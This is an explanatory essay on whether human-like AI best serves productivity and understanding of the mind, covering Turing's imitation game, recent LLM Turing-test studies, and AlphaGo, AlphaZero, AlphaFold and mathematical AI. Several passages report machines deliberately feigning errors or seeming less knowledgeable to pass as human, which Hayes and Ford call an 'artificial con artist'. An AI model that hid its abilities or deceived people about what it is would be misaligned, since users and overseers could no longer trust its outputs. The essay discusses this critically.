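# Is human-like AI the best route to productivity and to understanding the human mind?

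## What is the claim, and what makes an AI system human-like?

Human-like artificial intelligence is AI that resembles people in how it behaves, what it can do, what it learned from, or how it works inside. Researchers have pursued it since 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether a machine could answer typed questions so well that people would take it for a human being. Companies want such systems because they could do work that people now do, and cognitive scientists want them because building something like a mind may show how minds work.

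In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) describes the potential benefits of human-like AI as much higher productivity, more leisure (since people who produce more per hour can take some of the gain as free time) and, "perhaps most profoundly", a better understanding of our own minds. But most of the essay warns that machines that imitate workers can take away those workers' bargaining power, and it argues that machines that extend human abilities create more value.

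The claim has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that human-like AI will raise productivity and help us understand the human mind. Few people would deny that it could bring some of these benefits. The strong version, which is worth debating, is that it will bring more of them than AI that works differently from people and does what people cannot. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "human-like" means.

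### The imitation game

The best-known standard of human likeness comes from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). It describes a game in which an interrogator sends questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. They type their answers so that their voices don't identify them. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. In the usual modern version, called the Turing test, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine, and both try to pass for the person. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a variant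 of the game, points out that this prediction was separate from the test, though people often treat the figure as the pass mark.

### Four senses of "human-like"

The game tests one kind of likeness, but people who call a system "human-like" often mean another kind. In *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), a product manager meant that the system responds as a person would, a content manager meant that its sentences read like a person's, and a user experience designer pointed to the training text, which is written in a human way.

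An AI system can be human-like in four senses. The first is *behaviour*, or what the system outputs. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, include here a system's errors, its uncertainty and the spread of its answers, as well as the answers themselves. The second is *level of ability*, or how well the system does and at which tasks. The third is *source of training*, or what the system learned from, which could be human writing or nothing human at all. The fourth is *inner workings*, or the structures and steps that produce the output. A system can be human-like in one sense but not another. For example, Ying and colleagues note that a system might reach human-like judgments through entirely non-human internal representations.

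A pocket calculator, AlphaZero and a language model of the kind behind today's chatbots show how much the senses of "human-like" can differ. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by self-play, meaning games against copies of itself. AlphaZero and the language model need a little explanation first because both rely on neural networks.

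A neural network consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. In a network that recognises pictures, the first layers may respond to edges and the deeper ones to whole faces. These features emerge without anyone programming them in, as a training algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the network's mistakes. Engineers call the units neurons, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, describes the resemblance to biological neurons as loose.

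Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the network processes a vast amount of text, mostly written by people, and its weights change until it predicts well what comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given the question "What is the capital of Italy?", it may well produce three more quiz questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers "Rome". *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical handbook, distinguishes three methods of post-training. Developers can train the model on example answers, reward it for answers that match people's preferences, or reward it for answers that pass a program's check, such as a test of code the model wrote.

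| | Behaviour | Level of ability | Source of training | Inner workings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Unlike people: instant and exact | Far above people in arithmetic, nil elsewhere | None; engineers wrote the rules | In outline, like a clerk with a rule book |
| AlphaZero | Unlike people: "almost alien" chess | Above every human player at chess, shogi and Go, nil elsewhere | Its own games, no human ones | Mostly unlike: a neural network plus a search through many positions |
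| Language model | Like people in short typed chats, with the right instructions | Uneven: far above most people at some tasks, below them at others | Mostly human text, then partly its own attempts | Loosely brain-inspired units; any deeper likeness is in dispute |

The calculator's last cell reflects an older meaning of "computer". In 1950 the word could also mean a person who did sums for a living by following fixed rules, and Turing explains digital computers as machines that carry out any operation such a person could. In that limited sense the calculator has human-like workings, though they are nothing like those of someone adding in their head. Its behaviour would show within a minute that it isn't human. People gave AlphaZero the rules of its games and very little else. Brynjolfsson quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that it plays neither like a human nor like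 a program.

Language models are the hard case, since the verdict changes from column to column and sometimes within one.

An AI system can be human-like in its behaviour. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then decide which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators chose it over the real person in 73% of games. When the same model was given little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator, they chose it in 36%. Its human-like behaviour therefore depended on its instructions as well as the model itself, and was not reliable without the persona.

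AI systems have a pattern of abilities unlike a person's. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did badly on a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. No leading model had got past the first level of one of these games. Much of the trouble lay in the software around the model. Once that software let GPT-5.6 Sol retain its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, the model finished all six levels of that game. By September, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% across the benchmark with the standard software, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. With OpenAI's own software it scored 99.9%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Particular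 weaknesses disappear within months, so it would be a mistake to rely on any one of them as evidence. But the overall pattern is still unlike a person's, since a mathematician who could settle a famous conjecture would not need special software to reach the second level of a puzzle game.

Language models learn from human text, but from far more of it than a person encounters. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, and language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Some of the training material also no longer comes from people. When a program marks a model's own attempts at a problem, the training is closer to AlphaZero's practice games against itself than to reading human text. Developers also increasingly use text produced by other models.

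The inner workings of a brain and a language model have a limited similarity, in that both contain many connected units whose connections change with learning. A good conversation with the model does not show that they are more alike than this, because very different mechanisms can produce the same sentence.

### Why human-like is not the same as human-level

Human-level AI performs at least as well as people on a task or range of tasks, however it does so. Human-like AI has to match people, so performing better than they do makes a system less human-like, just as performing worse does. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose measuring level alone. They would test a system on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compare its performance on each with that of a sample of adults with at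 least an upper secondary education. The framework deliberately leaves out how the system achieves its results.

Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine common tests of AI, on subjects such as irony, moral permissibility and social situations, and gave them to 117 people. On average, the people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On one test, which asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model with a perfect score on these tests would therefore count as better than human but behave unlike the people in the study. Whether a developer should aim for perfect scores or human-like behaviour depends on the task. Ying and colleagues argue that likeness matters most where no correct answer exists, as with humour, and that copying human errors may do harm in tasks like theorem proving.

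Turing also recognised that a machine has to hide some of its ability if it is to behave more like a human. In a sample exchange in his 1950 paper, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error there, but he says later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

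Another reason Brynjolfsson avoids "human-level" is that the phrase suggests intelligence runs along a single line, perhaps with people at the top. A 1970s calculator beats everyone at multiplication, and a chimpanzee beats us at short-term memory. For the same reason, he says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), taken literally, would not be human-like, because it could solve any problem that any existing human, animal or machine can solve. No person can multiply like a calculator, remember like a chimpanzee, play chess like AlphaZero and also comfort a child.

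Most people who use the term mean something narrower. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), for instance, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) objects that human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good only compared with other people, and programs on ordinary computers play far better. Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. One side seems to be talking about what a brain could learn in principle, and the other about what people manage in a lifetime. Neither position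 gives any reason to expect the most capable possible system to have a human profile of abilities.

### What a system is like and what people use it for

The economic half of the claim is about *labour productivity*, the value of output divided by the hours worked to produce it. If a bakery's staff add £600 of value in 20 hours, their productivity is £30 an hour, and if a new oven cuts the work to 15 hours, it rises to £40. As the hours approach zero, the ratio grows without limit, which is why full automation sounds attractive. But a rising ratio does not guarantee more goods. If output fell by a fifth while hours fell by half, productivity would rise by 60%, but there would be less to share out. Brynjolfsson thinks this is possible but unlikely.

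*Automation* means having a machine do a task that a person did before, as a washing machine does with laundry. *Augmentation* means using a machine, such as a microscope, to let people do their work better or do things they could not do before. A machine is a *substitute* for labour if it lowers the demand for a worker's skill, as electronic computers did for the clerks who once calculated by hand. It is a *complement* if it raises that demand. For example, an employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry more passengers further, and Brynjolfsson notes that demand for flights then grew so much that the number of pilots rose.

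Automation and augmentation describe how people use a system, while human likeness describes the system itself. The same calculator took over a clerk's sums and let an engineer try out ten designs in an afternoon. The power loom put hand weavers out of work even though it resembles a weaver in none of the four senses. Conversely, some human-like systems augment people. *AI Automatons* (2025), a classification of systems that imitate people, lists a system's intended use separately from the features it imitates, and the uses include enhancing a person's ability to do a task as well as replacing somebody.

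The debate often conflates resembling humans with replacing them. Brynjolfsson contrasts AI for "augmenting humans" with AI for "mimicking them", which suggests that AI cannot do both. Yet the same essay grants that most technologies have elements of both automation and augmentation, and that much depends on how people deploy them. Jones and Bergen call the Turing test a measure of "substitutability", meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, and then discuss the automation of jobs. But the games in their experiment typically lasted about four minutes, and the interrogator made small talk in 61% of them. Resemblance and replacement may well be connected, since a machine that does just what a worker does is an obvious candidate for the worker's job. But replacement also depends on what employers and customers decide, so a definition of human-like AI cannot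 establish the connection.

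## Did Turing make imitation the goal of AI, and what did passing his test show?

Brynjolfsson names the "Turing Trap" after Turing, tracing the goal of imitating people to the 1950 paper. Turing did propose imitation as a test, and he wanted someone to build a machine that could pass it. But he did not claim that a machine must resemble a person to think, and much of the later argument depends on this point.

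### What Turing argued

Turing opens with the question "Can machines think?" but sets it aside almost at once. Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think", and if those came from ordinary usage, the answer would come from an opinion poll, which he calls absurd. He asks instead whether a machine could do well in the imitation game. The game is played in typed text so that physical differences don't affect the result. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

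Turing then raises an objection to his own game. A man who tried to pass for a machine would fail immediately, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. A machine might likewise fail to pass for a man, yet do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing calls this objection very strong, and replies only that it need not trouble us if some machine can play the game well anyway. On this view, passing would be enough to show that a machine thinks, but failing would not show that it doesn't. AlphaZero's inability to hold a conversation, for example, doesn't tell us whether it thinks.

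Turing made two other forecasts alongside the one about five-minute conversations. He thought a machine would need storage for about a billion binary digits, half of what he estimated the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held. Llama 3.1-405B, one of the models that eventually passed, has 405 billion weights, so it would need hundreds of times as much storage even at one digit per weight. He also expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", but people still disagree about whether machines think.

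Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that at this rate sixty people might write a billion digits in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He suggested instead writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would contain "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then alter it and try again. This resembles evolution, but it should be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often guess what change would help. The teacher would use rewards and punishments, but would also give orders in some language, because rewards and punishments alone convey too little information.

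Turing wanted human-like behaviour and proposed something like a human source of training, but he did not ask for human-like inner workings. He dismissed the fact that brains and computers both run on electricity as a very superficial similarity, and he expected the machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it.

### The case that the test harms AI

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), AI researchers Hayes and Ford argued that the test had become a burden on their field. They interpreted the test as a literal research goal, with some reason, since they could quote a 1993 textbook that defined AI as the attempt to build a system that reliably passes it.

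Some of their complaints are about the test as an experiment. The machine passes when the interrogator fails to find a difference, so the result depends on how clever the interrogator is. Psychology students learn early not to design experiments that succeed by finding no difference, because someone who looked harder, or differently, might have found one. The test also can't measure partial progress, since a player who slipped up in a tenth of what they said would lose nearly every time. Whitby's *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* makes the same complaint, and adds that commentators were the first to use the word "test" for what Turing was careful to call a game.

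Hayes and Ford also object that the game rewards a machine for hiding any talent that people lack, so researchers would end up building "an artificial con artist". They describe a winner of the Loebner competition, an annual contest for chatbots, that sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed. In the same competition, some judges took a woman for a machine because her paragraphs were long and well written. It is also unclear who would want a machine that passes for human, since there is no shortage of people and many programs are valuable because they are unlike us. Hayes and Ford write that "a truly human-like program would be nearly useless", and they would rather have machines that amplify thinking the way hydraulic power amplifies muscle.

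They support this with the history of flight. For centuries inventors tried to make something that flew like a bird. Hayes and Ford think this was sensible at first, since birds were the only example and nobody knew which parts mattered. But inventors kept imitating birds for a long time, and around 1900 one took out a US patent on a flying suit covered with feathers. The Wright brothers divided the problem into parts, such as lift, lateral stability and the ratio of power to weight, and solved each with whatever worked, including box kites and launch catapults.

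The study of birds also benefited. Engineers discovered the aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift, by experimenting with artificial flyers, because a real bird's wing is too complex and flexible to suggest the idea. Once they had the theory, they could recognise a gull's wing as an aerofoil. If Hayes and Ford are right, giving up imitation led to both better flying machines and a better understanding of birds. That would count against both parts of the claim that human-like AI is the best route to productivity and to understanding the human mind.

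Flight is only one case, though, and too much can be made of it. Even by Hayes and Ford's account, Otto Lilienthal based the wings and tails of his pioneering gliders on bird anatomy, so copying was of some use. Anyone can also see whether a machine has stayed in the air without comparing it to a bird, whereas success in conversation depends on how people respond, and it is hard to describe the goal without mentioning people. Hayes and Ford thought that human conversation might always be beyond computers, and that guess has not held up.

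### Gonçalves's defence

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) replies that critics like these attack something Turing never proposed. It reads the game as a thought experiment. Turing introduces the game in little more than three of his paper's 28 pages. He also keeps changing its details, which would be odd in a plan for a real experiment but is normal in an illustration. The AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky never considered running it. They took from Turing the aim of getting machines to do things we would call intelligent if a person did them, which is closer to human-level AI than to human-like AI.

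According to Gonçalves, Turing's first choice of testbed was chess, not conversation. He was happy with it until 1949, when the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected that chess was unimpressive because it follows rules. They wanted to see a machine master language. Jefferson said that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered by imagining an oral examination in which the examiner asks a sonnet's author whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day". He doubted that Jefferson would still call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep giving good answers to questions like that.

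The claim that Turing excluded trick machines is less well supported, because it fits his 1951 lecture better than his 1950 paper. Gonçalves blames the tricks on Joseph Weizenbaum, whose scripted chatbot ELIZA played a psychotherapist in 1966, and who called the experiment a striking form of Turing's test. Turing hoped that a machine would pick up human fallibility naturally as it learned. In the lecture he said that planning a machine's education so that it grew into a form chosen in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". But in the 1950 paper he allows any digital computer to play, including the machine that makes arithmetical mistakes on purpose. He apparently noticed the tension, because next to the remark about natural fallibility he tells the reader to reconcile it with an earlier passage.

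It also seems too strong to call the game only a thought experiment. Turing writes that "our problem" is to find out how to program machines to play it, and that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying. So he did set imitation as a goal, but as a way to convince doubters that machines can think. The contests and the textbook definition were other people's work. (Gonçalves also finds the line between automation and augmentation too vague to support Brynjolfsson's warning, but that is a dispute about economics.)

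### Language models take the test

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report their experiment in full and add a longer version. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The analysis covers 1,023 games of up to five minutes. In the longer version, 205 people from Prolific played 396 fifteen-minute games, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then.

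The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
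| Llama 3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could catch a weak program, and interrogators usually did. This answers much of the complaint about detecting nothing. So does GPT-4.5's score, because interrogators detected a difference when they chose it over real people significantly more often than chance. Jones and Bergen explain this odd result by saying that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and a machine may fit that idea better than a real person does. Some people chose ELIZA, for example, because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

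Without the persona the models did much worse, although their instructions still included recent news and a description of the game. Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona doesn't undermine the result, because every program needs instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into the model. That is fair, but they picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so people partly decided what would seem human. If Gonçalves is right that Turing ruled out machines engineered to pass, the persona looks rather like coaching.

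A Finnish experiment removes most of that worry. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that human players received and had it write its own instructions. The only rule they added was that its answers should be about as long as the human's. They expected the model to fail, since models are trained on much less everyday Finnish than English. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. Judges went wrong most often when they relied on language, for instance by taking slang as a sign of a human.

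The objection about detecting nothing is stronger here. The study had no weak program for comparison, and with 33 definite verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The same problem affects a harder version of the game in *Who are you?*, where a system used ten years of one author's messages to impersonate that author to friends and colleagues. They picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, but with so few rounds, that result can't be distinguished from guessing.

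### What a pass is evidence of

Passing Turing's test is good evidence that a system can hold a short, convincing conversation with a stranger. Older language models couldn't do this, and Jones and Bergen cite earlier three-party tests in which interrogators identified them as machines more than 90% of the time.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence of general intelligence. Only about 12% of the games in the five-minute studies included questions about knowledge or reasoning, so few interrogators attempted anything like Turing's examination on the sonnet. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human. A model therefore did better if it seemed less knowledgeable, much as Hayes and Ford had warned. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game may be a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence.

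Even as a test of human-like behaviour, Turing's test detects only the differences that people notice. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) ran 25,650 Turing-like tests on tasks such as captioning pictures, associating words and chatting, using older systems than those above. Human judges were often wrong, and simple machine-learning programs did better at the same job, so the answers must have contained differences that people overlooked. How well a system imitated people also had little to do with its scores on standard measures of performance. Judges who read finished conversations were often fooled, but those who could question GPT-3.5 and a human themselves identified the machine every time.

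Passing the test shows almost nothing about a system's inner workings. Instructions to adopt a persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing its weights, so the judges' verdicts could not have depended on whether the network was built like a brain.

Gonçalves nevertheless draws two scientific lessons from the success of these machines. One builds on Turing's comparison of minds to atomic piles. When a neutron enters a small pile, the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough pile it keeps growing. Turing suggested that most minds respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, that a few turn it into a whole theory, and that a machine might be made to do the same. Gonçalves sees something similar in machine learning, where systems generalise better once their data and computing power pass certain thresholds. The analogy is loose, because Turing was writing about what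 a mind does with an idea, not how much material it learns from. He also admitted that the passage was not a convincing argument. Moreover, the evidence on scale comes from comparing models of different sizes, which does not require an imitation game.

The lesson about language is more solid. Gonçalves argues that these models have shown that a machine can master human language from patterns in how people use words, without anyone writing the rules by hand, though developers also train the models with feedback on their answers. Turing's idea of a child machine that starts with blank sheets turned out to be workable, even if training it took far more text than any child has read. Fooling an interrogator doesn't show whether children learn to speak in a similar way.

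## Do machines that copy people outperform machines that find their own methods?

Turing's child machine would have had a human teacher. The board game Go is a good test of how much such a teacher helps, because DeepMind built a series of programs to play it. Most of them began by copying people, but the strongest, AlphaGo Zero, trained without any human games. Unlike most work, though, Go has a definite winner and is easy for a program to practise. The systems that now lead in mathematics learned first from human writing and then practised on their own.

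### How AlphaGo learned from people

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. A strong program has to estimate which moves are worth examining and who is winning in positions it hasn't played to the end.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how AlphaGo learned to make these guesses. They first trained a neural network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move the human player had chosen. In games it had not seen, this "policy network" predicted the move correctly 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best previous system from another research group.

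A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training algorithm made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The training now aimed at winning rather than resembling people, and the new network beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

AlphaGo also needed a "value network" to estimate who would win from a given position. When the researchers trained one on human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same outcome. They needed far more games than people had recorded, so they used the self-play network to generate them and took 30 million positions, each from a different game.

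During a match, these networks guided AlphaGo's search through possible continuations. AlphaGo used the policy network to select moves to explore. It evaluated the resulting positions by combining the value network's estimates with the results of quick simulated games played to the end. It then played the move it had explored most often. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. The following March, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

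The policy network that copied people was better at suggesting moves for this search than the self-play network, even though the self-play network could beat it. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people choose a varied range of promising moves, while self-play had trained the network to concentrate on the single best one.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned without them

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed human games from training. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started in 2017 with the rules of Go and a network with random weights. For each position, the network produces a probability *p* for each possible move and a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

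1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation favours moves that have led to good positions so far, plus a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *N* is how often the search has already tried it. The bonus gets promising moves a hearing and then fades.
2. The search turns its visit counts into a new set of probabilities, *π*. These usually pick much stronger moves than *p*, because they take account of what happens next.
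3. When the game ends, the rules settle the winner, *z*, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that *p* moves closer to *π* and *v* moves closer to *z*. The improved network then guides the next round of games.

The fourth step minimises (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖². The first term penalises bad forecasts of the winner, the second penalises disagreement with the search, and the third keeps the weights, *θ*, small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

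AlphaGo Zero still learned by copying, but it copied the moves its own search selected. Unlike a fixed collection of human games, these examples improved along with the player, because a better network produces a better search.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million training games, AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100–0, using 4 specialised chips against the earlier version's 48. A larger AlphaGo Zero then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. The table gives ratings from DeepMind's internal tournament, on a scale where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning.

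| Program | What it learned from | Notable result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then more self-play | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then AlphaGo Zero's method | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Self-play only | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

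In a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote that systems based on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. AlphaGo Master makes the contrast less stark, because it started from human games and still became far stronger than any person. Starting with human examples therefore doesn't limit a program to human level if it goes on to practise. Master is also the fairest comparison with AlphaGo Zero, since they shared a network design and a training method. But Master kept some hand-designed features, so Zero's 89–11 win doesn't show how much the human games weakened Master, if at all.

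DeepMind then extended the method to chess and shogi as AlphaZero. In a thousand-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading program that judged positions by rules people had written, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Brynjolfsson quotes the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer as "absolutely convinced" that AlphaZero's superiority came from not having learned from humans. That may be right, but Stockfish and AlphaZero also searched and judged positions in quite different ways, so the Go programs are better evidence.

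### Why the better imitator was the worse player

The AlphaGo Zero paper compared a network that learned Go by playing against itself with one of the same design trained to predict human moves. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games. The self-trained network predicted 49.0% after three days of training, and a larger self-trained network predicted 51.3% after 40 days. Yet the smaller self-trained network was beating the human-trained one at Go within its first 24 hours of training.

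The two networks were learning to do different things. Suppose that in some position seven experts out of ten choose a natural-looking move that narrowly loses, and three choose an ugly one that wins. A network that predicts experts will learn to prefer the natural move, while one that learns from results will prefer the ugly one, however few people would play it. The imitator also learned mostly from amateurs' games, and its training rewarded it as much for reproducing their mistakes as their good moves.

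The error figures in the paper fit this explanation. The self-trained network was worse than the human-trained one at predicting professionals' moves, but better at predicting who would win their games. Its average squared error in predicting the winner was 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network. A sentence in the main text gives the opposite ranking, but the figures are clear.

The gap in prediction was also strikingly small. AlphaGo Zero, which had never seen a human game, chose the professional's move about half the time. Silver and colleagues found that it rediscovered several standard corner sequences before settling on variations that nobody had known. However, it learned about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, whereas human beginners learn about them early. So a machine can come to behave partly like people without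 copying them, because it faces the same problem.

### AlphaFold had nobody to copy

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) suggested that similar techniques might help with protein folding. DeepMind later made a breakthrough on that problem with a system called AlphaFold, but AlphaFold used neither human players' choices nor self-play.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. No one can tell the shape by looking at the sequence of amino acids, and working it out in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had measured and deposited in a public archive, and from some of its own confident predictions. To predict a new structure, it compares the sequence with related ones from other species. If two positions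 in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch when the protein folds.

The main test of protein structure prediction was a contest held every two years. Organisers gave entrants protein sequences whose structures laboratories had worked out but not yet published, so entrants couldn't have seen the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, and researchers generally regard a score of around 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

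"Human data" can therefore mean either records of human judgment or measurements that people collected. People spent decades collecting AlphaFold's training data, but it records how proteins fold, not how people guess they fold. The quality of the measurements limits such a system, while human skill at prediction does not.

### Language models copy first and practise later

Language models first learn from human examples, much as AlphaGo did, and some of their post-training resembles AlphaGo's self-play, so it is hard to say whether they copy people or find their own methods.

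Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI should learn more from practice and less from human data. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, so they are not neutral, but they acknowledge what human data achieved. In the 2010s, systems that learned by trial and error mastered board games and video games but got little further, because real problems rarely come with a simulator and an exact score. Human text contained examples of many kinds of tasks. Models trained on it could write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents, and researchers largely gave up the older approach.

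Silver and Sutton think AI systems gained this breadth but became less able to make discoveries. The training text doesn't contain proofs that nobody has found. Human ratings have a similar problem if the raters judge an answer before anyone has tried it, because a system can't learn a good strategy that its raters don't appreciate. For example, an expert might approve a cake recipe after only reading it. If someone eats the cake and reports that it was good, the essay counts that report as experience, even though it comes from a person, because it is evidence of what the recipe produces. Silver and Sutton suggest that a model trained only on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appealing to spirits, and would have needed to interact with the world to find out that this was wrong.

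Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. These numbers don't measure how much each set contributed, since the human proofs may have made the rest possible.

The Chinese company DeepSeek came closer to separating the stages in early 2025. It took a model that had only been through pre-training and rewarded it for correct answers, without first showing it worked solutions. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. But its reasoning was difficult to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek first trained the version it recommended to users on some example solutions. These extra human examples mostly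 made the model easier to follow.

Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or brings out ones that pre-training had already produced. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after the training, letting them try the same problems many times. The trained models did better on a single try, but given enough tries, the original models solved at least as many problems. This suggests the rewards mainly made good answers more frequent. Later that year, researchers at Nvidia trained a model for much longer and reported that it solved some problems the original never solved. Both findings may be right, because training could strengthen existing abilities at first and add new ones if it continues for long enough. However, both come from models much smaller than today's best.

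### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 a language model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859, which is hard to explain as simple imitation. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, every zero of this function lies on the line where the real part of *s* is ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The positions of the zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a smooth estimate.

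In August, someone at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the proportion of zeros proved to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product of the request. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model tried 650 ideas that didn't work before coordinating about 60 subordinate copies of itself. Anthropic wrote at the time that it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a full proof.

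Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof on 20 November. By his account, he saw how two ideas might combine in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then went well beyond him, supplying technical constructions in an area of mathematics he didn't know well. He published before he had mastered the whole argument.

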